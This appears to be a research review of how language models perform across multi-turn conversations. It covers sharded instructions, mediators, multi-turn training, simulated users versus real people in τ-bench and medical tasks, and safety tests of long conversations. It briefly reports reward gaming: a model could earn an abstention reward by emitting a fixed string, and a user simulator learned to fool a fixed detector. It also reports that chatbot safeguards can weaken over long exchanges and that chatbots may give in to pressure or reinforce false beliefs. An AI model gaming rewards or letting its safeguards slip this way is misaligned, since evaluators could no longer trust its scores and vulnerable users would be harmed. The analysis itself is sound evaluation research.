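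The formula assumes that the conversation affects the model's reply only through what the model infers the user wants. The Recap results cast doubt on this. Recap's last message states the whole task, so the model should infer the user's intent correctly and do about as well as in Concat, but it does much worse. Liu and colleagues could reply that the earlier conversation still confuses the model about the user's intent. But then the drop in performance would come from the earlier conversation rather than from anything the user left out.

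### Can larger models or better training help?

Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem. They argue that users leave out details, so the conversation doesn't contain the necessary information. A larger model is only better at guessing what an average user would want.

This is true at turn 4 of the snowball problem, when no model could know that Jay's snowballs melt unusually fast, but the user mentions the melting at turn 5. In the Sharded condition, the user has normally supplied every detail by the last turn, and models given the same shards in Concat do almost as well as in Full. Liu and colleagues also write that the model usually has the facts in Sharded and fails to apply them. Their argument therefore explains why an early answer may be wrong, but not why the model fails to correct it or why training could not teach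 it to.

As further support, they cite a "relative performance degradation" of about 60% for every model in the results from Laban and colleagues. This is almost certainly a misreading, because those models kept 61% of their Full scores on average and so lost 39%. Losses also ranged from 34% to almost 50%. Even identical losses would not prove that the models share the same idea of an average user, since a common tendency to rely on earlier replies could produce the same result.

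### A mediator between user and model

Liu and colleagues propose a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. A second model then answers that request without seeing the original conversation. Another model derives rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks. The researchers used five examples from each of the four tasks for this and left them out of the test.

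| Model | Full | Sharded | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper gives GPT-5.2's Full average as 92.7, but its scores on the four tasks average 91.1.)

Without the mediator, the models lost between 36% and 47% of their Full scores. Liu and colleagues had put the shards in a logical order, so a confusing order can't be the main cause. The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss for each model. For GPT-4o-mini, it scored much higher than summarising the conversation (54.7) or using Mem0 (56.5), which stores facts about the user and retrieves them later. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has to understand how the user's earlier statements apply to the current request, as well as remember them.

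The results fit the explanation based on earlier replies equally well, because the model that answers no longer receives those replies. Under one example rule, the mediator takes details only from the user and ignores the AI's responses. The example rules are also general advice about rewriting requests, with nothing about a particular user's habits, although in the theory the mediator recovers the user's intent by knowing those habits.

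The mediator experiment has no Concat condition, in which the model receives all the shards at once as a list. This condition would have shown whether the mediator needs to interpret anything. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 with Concat on the same four tasks, more than 10 points above its score with the mediator. The comparison is imperfect because the list used the original shards, while the mediator had to work from a whole conversation. A fairer test would copy the user's actual messages into a new conversation, without the model's replies, and compare the result with the mediator's version.

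## Have newer models and multi-turn training closed the gap?

Laban and colleagues measured the 39% loss on models from early 2025 and before. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later ran the same six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33% loss. Provenance Brief (2026), which summarised the article in February, gives GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 as examples of the newer models. The "up to" in the headline is misleading because the article compares the 33% with the earlier average of 39%.

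The improvement may also be smaller than six points. The 39% loss compares Sharded with Full, but The Decoder says the new figure compares Sharded with Concat. The original models kept about 61% of their Full scores in Sharded and 95.1% in Concat, so their loss against Concat was roughly $1 - 0.61/0.951 = 36\%$. If The Decoder's description is right, the loss has shrunk by only about three points. Microsoft's project page doesn't clarify which comparison the new figure uses, since in April 2026 it still gave only the 39% figure.

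The newer models improved most on Python, where some lost only 10% to 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already lost only 16% on Code in the original experiment, where the average loss was 29%.

Other tests of recent models had mixed results. When Li and colleagues scored only the last reply, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 lost less between Full and Sharded than the older GPT-4o did. But in the mediator experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 without the mediator lost a larger share of its Full score than GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 are the newest models in any of these tests, so the results don't show how much GPT 6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon, which lead the MultiChallenge leaderboard, would lose.

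### When the system has to search

Handa and Azad found an average loss of 11.7% for systems that search documents, which rose to 16.3% when the system searched with only the user's latest message. The table shows how much of the loss came from rewording the question (Full to Concat) and how much from spreading it over several turns (Concat to Sharded). It gives F1 scores, averaged over ten models, for four of the seven search methods with all the user's messages in the query.

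| Search method | Full | Change after rewording | Further change over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches keywords) | 36.5 | −11.7 | +5.2 |
| Dense (matches meaning) | 45.4 | −7.2 | +1.2 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | −7.1 | +0.3 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | −1.4 | −3.4 |

Averaged over all seven methods, rewording lowered scores by 5.8 points and the conversation raised them by 0.6, so rewording accounted for the entire net loss. Worse search results may not explain all of this loss, because the model also receives the reworded question. Even without any search, rewording lowered scores by 2.5 points. HippoRAG, by contrast, lost more from the conversation itself. Its search is less sensitive to wording because a language model first picks out the names in the query.

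But the small net effect of conversation hides a difficulty, because the extra searches and attempts at an answer can make up for other losses. Handa and Azad therefore looked at cases where the system had found every supporting passage in both Full and Sharded. Sharded still scored 11.6 points lower, so the models were failing to use evidence they had.

The size of the loss also varied a lot between models. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both conditions but lost 5.4 points on average, while Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7. Llama 3.3 70B started 5.1 points ahead of Gemma and finished about level with it. Gemma's unreliability nearly doubled, but its average shows that a model can come close to closing the gap on this kind of question.

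### Users who change their minds

Laban told The Decoder that he expects models to do worse outside the laboratory, particularly when users change their minds during a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated such users by working backwards from ordinary benchmark questions. They used GPT 5.1 to split each question into a goal and its conditions, then to invent earlier goals and wrong values for the conditions, which the user later abandons. Every conversation ends at the original question, so the benchmark's own scorer can grade the final answer.

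The user can change the request during the conversation in three ways: by revealing another condition, as in the sharded conversations; by revising a condition, for example by moving a restaurant search from New York to Brooklyn; or by switching to a new goal, such as booking a table. A user named Jay might first ask how many snowballs he can make in two hours at 25 an hour, then correct the rate to 20, and then ask how long he needs to make 60.

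The main test used each kind of change twice, over seven turns. It covered mathematics (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD-SQL), research questions that need a search (BrowseComp+) and software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified). The table shows the percentage correct for five of the nine models, first on the original question and then at the end of the conversation.

| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software |
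|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0, 80.5 | 80, 71 | 65, 57 | 86, 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0, 82.0 | 75, 72 | 51, 40 | 86, 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5, 79.5 | 75, 68 | 55, 52 | 86, 72 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5, 79.5 | 75, 67 | 50, 33 | 84, 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5, 78.5 | 76, 53 | 36, 15 | 76, 76 |

Relative losses on mathematics and database queries ranged from 4% to 30%, which fits the drops of up to roughly 30% that Tack and colleagues describe. But on search, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 58% and Mistral Large 3 lost 71%. Three models, including Grok 4.20, solved none of the 50 software tasks in conversation.

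Those zeros probably have little to do with understanding the user. Tack and colleagues report that several models used up their limit of 100 tool calls (commands such as opening or searching a file) per turn. They raised the limit to 200 for DeepSeek V3.2, which lost nothing, and Kimi K2.6, which lost 16%. The samples are also small. With 100 database questions, Gemini's drop from 75 to 72 could easily be chance.

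A second experiment separated the three kinds of change. These are the results for GPT 5.5, again with two changes of each kind.

| What the user does | Mathematics | Database queries | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the original question | 99.0 | 80 | 65 |
| Reveals conditions | 96.0 | 76 | 46 |
| Revises conditions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 |
| Switches goals | 87.5 | 65 | 62 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 |

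Revealing the conditions gradually lowered GPT 5.5's mathematics score by only 3 points, compared with 27 for the average model in the original experiment. GPT 5.5 seems to handle gradual mathematics problems much better, even though only its last answer counted. But its conversation was easier, with three turns in total rather than a separate turn for each piece of information. On search, revealing the conditions gradually lowered its score by 19 points, so the problem remains.

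Switching goals lowered scores most on mathematics and database queries. The number of messages does not explain this. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0 on mathematics after one change of each kind, and 87.5 when Tack and colleagues lengthened the same conversation from four turns to seven by repeating messages. It scored 82.0 with two changes of each kind in seven turns. Extra reasoning did not help either, since GPT 5.1 scored 83.0 with its reasoning mode turned off.

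Part of the difficulty is working out what the user now wants. After each turn, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current request. It was right 98% of the time after two reveals and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches. In a related test on database queries, when they restated the complete current request in every message after the first, GPT 5.5's score with two switches rose from 65 to 75, recovering two thirds of the loss.

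Ambiguity in the conversations may explain some of this. People do not always make clear which earlier conditions still apply when they move to a new question, and there are no scores from people on the same conversations to show how clear they were.

### Learning from single-turn answers

If a model can solve a problem from a list of shards, its answers can be used to train it to solve problems when the shards arrive over a conversation. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open-weight models this way in *Found in Conversation*, using GSM8K problems that are not in the test.

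The first stage teaches the model to wait, using training conversations in which every reply before the last puts off answering. Early replies say only that information is missing, while later ones may ask for a particular detail. GPT-4o-mini wrote these replies and checked that any detail they asked for was missing and necessary. The last reply is normally a correct answer that the model being trained gave in Concat.

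The second stage uses two copies of the model. The teacher is the original model, which sees all the shards in one list and writes an answer. The student holds the sharded conversation and produces its own replies along the way. At each position $i$ in the teacher's answer, both copies give probabilities for the next word or part of a word. Call the teacher's probabilities $p_i$, the student's $q_i$, and their average $m_i$. Training reduces the average over all positions of

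$D_i = [KL(p_i, m_i) + KL(q_i, m_i)]/2$

where $KL$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. $D_i$ is zero when the teacher and student agree. The student thus learns to answer as if it had received the list, even with its own earlier replies in the history.

| Model | Concat before training | Sharded before | Sharded after | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
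| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

These gains are large. The four bigger models' Full and Concat scores changed by at most 4.4 points, so better mathematical ability alone does not explain their gains. The smallest model's Concat score changed more, falling from 60.2 to 52.6.

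The first stage, learning to wait, accounted for less than half of the improvement, raising Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7 to 55.6. Adding the second stage with ready-made earlier replies raised the score to 60.0, and having the student model write those replies itself raised it to 71.7. That last gain is consistent with evidence that models have trouble with their own earlier replies.

The training also reduced the opposite fault, never attempting an answer even after the user had supplied everything. Llama 3.1 8B did this in 22% of conversations before the training and 3% afterwards. For this model, learning to answer once it had the information may have mattered as much as learning to wait for it.

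Simple instructions were a poor substitute for training. When Chen and colleagues told the models not to calculate an answer until the user had supplied every value, Phi-4's score rose from 61.2 to 67.9, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 44.7 to 31.3. SeDT, a more elaborate method from Setti and colleagues that also needs no training, labels the user's earlier messages by estimated relevance before the model's last reply. It improved on Sharded for each of three older models on each of three tasks. Like Recap, however, it requires knowing which message is the last.

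### Conversation or the benchmark's format?

Training and test conversations in *Found in Conversation* follow the same pattern. The user opens with the goal, supplies one detail at a time, and never leaves anything out. A model could learn this pattern without getting better at conversation in general.

Chen and colleagues tested a variation in which the simulated user stated false values and corrected them later, as Tack and colleagues' users do when they revise a condition. The trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5%, compared with 71.0% on the same 20 problems without false values. The result is encouraging, but without a score for the untrained model under the same conditions, it's unclear how much of this ability came from the training.

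Chen and colleagues also tested the trained models on Database and Actions. Sharded scores rose by at least 25 points for every model on both tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 31.4 to 62.0 on Database and from 45.0 to 84.9 on Actions. They call these tasks out-of-domain, but they first trained each model further on 96 to 201 Database examples or 45 to 67 Actions examples.

The extra examples improved more than the models' handling of conversation. After training, Phi-4 scored 89.0 on Actions in Sharded, above the original model's 74.5 in Full. Chen and colleagues explain that the original often broke the scorer's strict rules for writing commands, and that the examples fixed this. So some of the gain would have appeared in a single turn too. To measure how much, they would have had to retest Full and Concat after the extra training, or test the mathematics-trained models without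 it.

It is also unclear whether gains from rival methods extend to tasks outside their training. In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to reply mid-conversation as it would if its own earlier replies were missing. Its average Sharded score rose from 52.8 to 66.1, or from 66.5% to 84.1% of its Full score. But the training included thousands of examples of each of the four test tasks.

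*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of the format problem. They used reinforcement learning with one reward for correct answers and another for declining to answer when the user had withheld information. Performance on the benchmark rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate of declining when appropriate rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. To earn the second reward, a reply only had to contain a set string such as "Abstain". A reply that asked Jay how fast his snowballs melt would earn nothing without that string, even though Jay would find the question far more useful.

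None of these methods has a control like that of Graf and colleagues, who repeated the training with only the first turn of each conversation.

Training can also help models handle users who change their minds. Tack and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics conversations with all three kinds of change. Its score on such conversations rose from 64 to 76, while its score on the original questions went from 94 to 95. The trained model still scored 19 points lower when the user's request changed.

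## Can simulated users stand in for people?

Simulated users can stand in for people when an evaluator wants to compare systems quickly or repeat the same conversation many times. They are less reliable for predicting how well a system will do with the public. Researchers who ran the same tasks with people and simulated users found that the simulated users were usually more polite and articulate and gave information sooner. Most of the simulated users also made the system look more successful than it was with people.

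### Why the user has to react

Besides causing conversation drift, recorded user messages can change how a model is judged. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 490 scenarios in which a user's requirements accumulate, conflict or change. In one, a beginner gradually adds barcode scanning, live synchronisation between several locations and demand forecasting to the requirements for an Excel inventory tracker, then asks for a timeline to build it all within a couple of months. A good reply has to say that this is no longer realistic.

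Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed. When the failing model received the user messages from the successful conversation, it passed 45.8% of the time. When the passing model received the messages from the failed conversation, it failed 54.2% of the time. Models that received the user messages from their own earlier conversations changed their result in only 3.6% of cases. Overall pass rates were still almost the same, at 35.0% with recorded messages and 36.5% with a user who responded to the model. Recorded messages can therefore give a reasonable average but the wrong result for a particular model on a particular task.

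Evaluators can fill the user's role in several ways:

- **Templates.** A program discloses information on a schedule, in ready-made sentences. This is cheap and predictable, but it may be too clear. In *TurnFlow*, templates raised the pass rate to 43.5%.
- **A prompted model.** A language model receives a description of the user and their goal, then writes the messages. This is the most common method, and the one in the sharding experiment by Laban and colleagues.
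- **A trained model.** A language model learns from the users' side of real conversations.
- **Real people.** They are the most realistic choice, and the slowest and most expensive.

*TurnFlow* simulates users by combining fixed rules with a language model. The rules decide what the user does next, such as correcting the model being tested or adding a constraint, and the language model writes the user's message.

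### A simulated customer and a real database check

The best-known test with a prompted user is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which contains 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent under test is a language model with a policy document and software tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

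One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. Her instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange for each delivered order. The agent therefore has to calculate both savings, tell her the figures (54.04 and 41.64), and return the bottle.

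A program then makes two checks. The final database must be identical to the one correct result, and the agent's messages must contain all the required information. The score is

$r = r_{action} × r_{output}$

where each part is 0 or 1. An agent that returned the bottle but mentioned only one of the two figures would score 0.

None of the three assumptions behind episodic evaluation holds in τ-bench. The customer can spread a request over several messages, the agent has to continue from its own replies, and the score depends on the outcome of the whole conversation. Unlike PARADISE, τ-bench gives no partial credit and doesn't penalise a long conversation.

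Scoring by outcome works only if each task has a single right outcome. If the instructions don't mention a payment method, for example, the simulated customer may choose a different one each time. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every shop task more than 40 times and examined those with low success rates for ambiguities. Even so, of 40 failed conversations they read, 4 failed because of a typo or ambiguity in the customer's instructions. The check can also be too lenient. An agent that returns the bottle without asking Davis to confirm breaks the shop's policy but still passes.

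### The chance of succeeding every time

A customer service agent has to handle the same request correctly again and again. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that $k$ repeated runs of a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate for that task is

$pass^k = \binom{c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$

which is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from all of them. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

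Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs. Its pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%. There are 15 ways to choose four runs from the six successes and 70 ways to choose four from all eight, so its pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The table compares two agents with the same average success.

| | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in six of eight runs on every task | 75% | 54% | 21% | 0% |
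| Always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks, never on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A company could safely give the second agent the tasks it handles well, whereas the first might fail any customer. Programming benchmarks often use a more generous measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. Pass@k makes sense when a developer can test several programs and keep one that works, but a customer normally gets only one conversation.

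Of the 12 models Yao and colleagues tested, GPT-4o did best, with a pass^1 of 61.2% on the shop tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61.2% on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been $0.612^8$, or about 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

Those scores are now out of date. A successor, τ²-bench, added telephone-support tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide someone else through part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) found that agents did much worse when they had to guide a user than when they could do everything themselves. By December 2025, however, OpenAI was reporting a score of 98.7% for GPT-5.2 on these tasks. With a score that high, it matters a great deal whether the simulated customer behaves like a real one.

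### The same tasks with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people. They recruited 451 participants online, gave them the customers' instructions, and had three separate groups each work through all 165 tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. They then repeated the tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

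The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, with a highest success rate of 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents.

Part of the 14-point gap may come from the role-play, though. Participants had to follow written instructions about somebody else's order, which they could misread or forget. Real customers make mistakes too, but they don't need instructions to know what they want. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 failed τ-bench conversations with people and 45 with a simulated user. It attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user and 24.5% to the agent. With simulated users, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%.

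Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 shop tasks of varying difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The simulation underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

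Chance explains some of this pattern. An agent that can do a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row ($0.8^5$), and any later test of that task will probably look better. The researchers used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to represent the simulated results, so the hardest tasks would have looked too hard, and the easiest too easy, even with a perfect simulated customer.

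Two of their other findings don't have this problem. When only the model playing the customer changed, the agent's success rate across all 115 shop tasks rose from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A gap that large between two agents would look like real progress. The agent also did better with white American speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 52.1% to 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. A benchmark with one standard simulated customer can't detect a difference like this.

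Zhou and colleagues also asked their participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The researchers take this as a sign that the check misses much of what users care about. But customers can't see the database or the company's full policy, so someone who receives a refund that the policy forbids may be delighted with the agent. A company would want both the check and the survey because they measure different things.

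### Too polite, too wordy and too quick to explain

Other studies have compared simulated users with the people in public collections of chatbot conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) selected 1,000 conversations in which someone spent at least four turns on a single task, such as writing a job application, and had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 simulators on 2,000 tasks taken from real conversations. The table shows some differences that these studies and the two τ-bench studies found.

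| | People | Simulated users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages with polite expressions | 19.9% | 39.2% (GPT-4o) | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Words written per conversation | 150 | 418 (GPT-4o-mini), 659 (GPT-5.2) | Liu and colleagues |
| Share of the task's details in the first message | 56% | 70% to 77% (GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Gul and colleagues |

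Simulated users probably help the agent most by giving information early. A real customer might give only a first name and say they need help with a return, while a simulated one adds a surname, an email address and an order number, so the agent doesn't have to find out what is missing. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, simulated users also praised the chatbot far more often than people did, and in τ-bench they tended to try another approach politely where a person might complain.

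Some simulated users err in the opposite direction. The simulated user in the sharding experiment reveals at most one detail per turn, more slowly than the real users in Gul and colleagues' data. In τ-bench, GPT-4o as the simulated user expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear.

Giving the simulated user a more detailed persona did not reliably help. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a persona suited to each task, such as an adult recently diagnosed with diabetes, it wrote 2,102 words per conversation and was less like people in how much it revealed about itself.

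The choice of personas can also change a benchmark's results. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) tested 17 chatbots with two sets of simulated users, one based on demographic profiles of Americans and the other on descriptions drawn from long chatbot conversations. A model judged that users had reached their goal in 96% of Claude Opus 4.7's conversations with the first set and 69% with the second. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also played the users in these runs, which may have biased the scores. But it did so for both sets, so this can't easily explain the difference.

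### Models trained to write as users do

Companies train chatbots to be helpful, clear and thorough, which makes them poor at imitating a hurried customer. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues therefore trained a model, UserLM-8B, to write the user's messages in real chatbot conversations. They found that a better assistant does not necessarily make a better simulated user. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on mathematics and programming problems solved in conversation when a model prompted to play the user took that role, and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues conclude that more realistic simulated users reveal weaknesses in assistants that prompted ones do not.

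The simulator may cause some of the drop. In Gul and colleagues' tests, UserLM-8B conveyed only 64.2% of a task's details on average, and an assistant can't solve a problem it never receives in full. In τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues found that the agent did worse with the four models trained to imitate users than with people, which they attribute to those models' limited ability to follow complicated instructions. A simulated user can thus make a system look better than it is by being helpful, or worse than it is by losing track of the task.

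Gul and colleagues tried to fix both problems in a new model, UserLM-2.0. They first trained it on real users' messages, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying the details of the task, ending the conversation at the right point and sounding natural. To judge naturalness, they trained a detector to tell real conversations from simulated ones. They had to retrain the detector every 25 steps because the simulator soon learned to exploit a fixed one by writing longer messages over fewer turns.

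They call a conversation valid if it conveys at least 80% of the details, ends properly, passes some basic quality checks, and has user messages that at least one of three detectors classifies as written by a person.

| User | Details conveyed | Convinced a detector | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
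| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

This is a large improvement on earlier simulators, but the test is lenient because a conversation passes if just one detector classifies it as real. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's conversations gave them an average probability of 9.4% of being real. The simulator also struggled with complicated requests. On tasks with seven details, only 12.6% of its conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real ones. Since its training data come from ordinary chatbot use, with no tools or databases, it may not simulate τ-bench's customers well.

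### Does a more natural user give a more accurate score?

A simulated user could sound exactly like a person and still succeed where people fail. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) therefore checked outcomes as well as style in *CUEing User Simulators*. They used 483 of the human conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time, and measured how far each simulator's success rate was from 61%.

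Their own method, CUE, turns a recorded conversation into a set of numbers that represents how the user behaved, then turns those numbers into written instructions for any language model. It can also generate new sets of numbers to simulate users like those in its training data. The table shows the error in the agent's success rate, in percentage points, for each method. All the methods imitated the recorded users except PPol, which generates a persona from the task alone.

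| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no persona | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| PPol | 45 | 22 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

Naturalness was a poor guide to accuracy. With GPT-5.4 Mini, PPol's conversations were the hardest for a model judge to distinguish from real ones, yet PPol's success rate was 22 points off, compared with 9 for an ordinary prompt. CUE helped a lot with Gemini, made no difference with GPT-5.4 Mini and made results worse with Llama. Kantharuban and Mueller recommend measuring outcomes directly, and their results support this.

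CUE also did better than RealUserSim on a writing task it had not trained on, in which a user and a chatbot write a document together and a model judge scores it out of 10. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the scores of CUE's simulated users differed from those of the people they imitated by 2.21 points on average, compared with 5.80 for RealUserSim. The scores of two people given the same assignment differed by 0.85 to 1.48 points.

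### What happens when the public uses a chatbot

HALIE, presented in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), was one of the first studies with real users to cover several tasks. People used four language models for five tasks, including crosswords, question answering and casual conversation. The models that did best without a user did not always help people most.

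*ChatBench* confirmed with newer models that a model's accuracy alone does not predict how accurate people will be when using it. Chang and colleagues collected more than 7,000 conversations about exam questions, then trained a simulated user on some of them. On new questions, this training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy by more than 20 points, so data from people can make a simulator more useful. Liu and colleagues object that the study checked the wording of only the simulator's first message.

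In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or any source they would normally use. They also tested the models on their own and with simulated patients.

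| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than those who used their usual sources. They often left out important symptoms, and when the chatbot suggested a relevant condition, they did not always include it in their answer. A test with simulated patients would have shown that performance dropped in conversation, but it would have greatly underestimated the drop.

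The gap of at least 26 points in naming conditions is larger than any that Zhou and colleagues found in τ-bench. This may be because the agent makes the final change to the database in τ-bench, whereas participants in the medical study had to interpret the advice and reach their own decision. A realistic simulated patient would therefore have to reproduce people's judgement as well as their way of writing. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also healthy people imagining an illness, and they may have been less careful than people worried about their own symptoms.

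### What simulators do well

Studies with people are expensive, and most are small. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 548 user-experience studies in which the median study had 20 participants. In 2024, a τ-bench conversation cost about 61 cents, including 23 cents for the simulated customer. Gul and colleagues estimate that UserLM-2.0 can produce 100 valid conversations for 11 cents.

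Simulated users are cheap enough to run each task many times. Measuring pass^8 on all 165 τ-bench tasks takes 1,320 conversations per agent, eight for each task. With people, each conversation would need someone new to the task, and it would be hard to tell differences between those people from inconsistency in the agent.

Simulators also allow controlled comparisons, because a researcher can change the agent and keep the user's instructions and model the same. The effect of the user model seems to depend on the test's design. When Chen and colleagues changed the model that words the user's messages in *TurnFlow*, no chatbot's pass rate moved by more than 4 points, whereas Seshadri and colleagues saw a change of almost 9 points in τ-bench. *TurnFlow* may be less sensitive to the user model because fixed rules determine what the user does next, but the two tests also differ in many other ways.

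A simulated user that overrates every system by the same amount can still rank them correctly. *SimulatorArena* (2025), by Dou, Galley and colleagues, offers some support for this. It collected 909 conversations in which people used chatbots for mathematics tutoring or document writing, and rated them. When simulated users were given profiles describing a person's background and writing style, their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's on both tasks. That is enough to tell a strong chatbot from a weak one, but probably not to separate two close competitors.

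There is less evidence for agents that use tools. Zhou and colleagues compared many simulators, as did Kantharuban and Mueller, but neither team tested whether people would rank several agents in the same order as simulated users do. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents on all the tasks with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set that covers every subject area and includes easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

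## What do single-reply tests miss about safety?

Single-reply tests can show whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions on request or refuses a harmless question. Other harms take several messages to develop. A chatbot may give in when the user keeps disagreeing, reinforce a false belief, or encourage someone to depend on it. Its safeguards may also weaken as the conversation goes on.

OpenAI warned in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A test that graded only the first reply would miss this failure. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be.

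In another of its examples, someone who has not slept for two nights tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The chatbot could reinforce this belief by exploring it with curiosity. A single-reply test could detect that mistake, but it can't show whether the belief grows as the conversation continues. Dependence is even harder to detect in one reply, because an invitation to talk again may be harmless once and a problem only when repeated.

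### What the laboratories test

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, reports that they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests of both single replies and conversations. In the conversation tests, Anthropic's policy experts specify an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. Each risk area has its own rubric, and a conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

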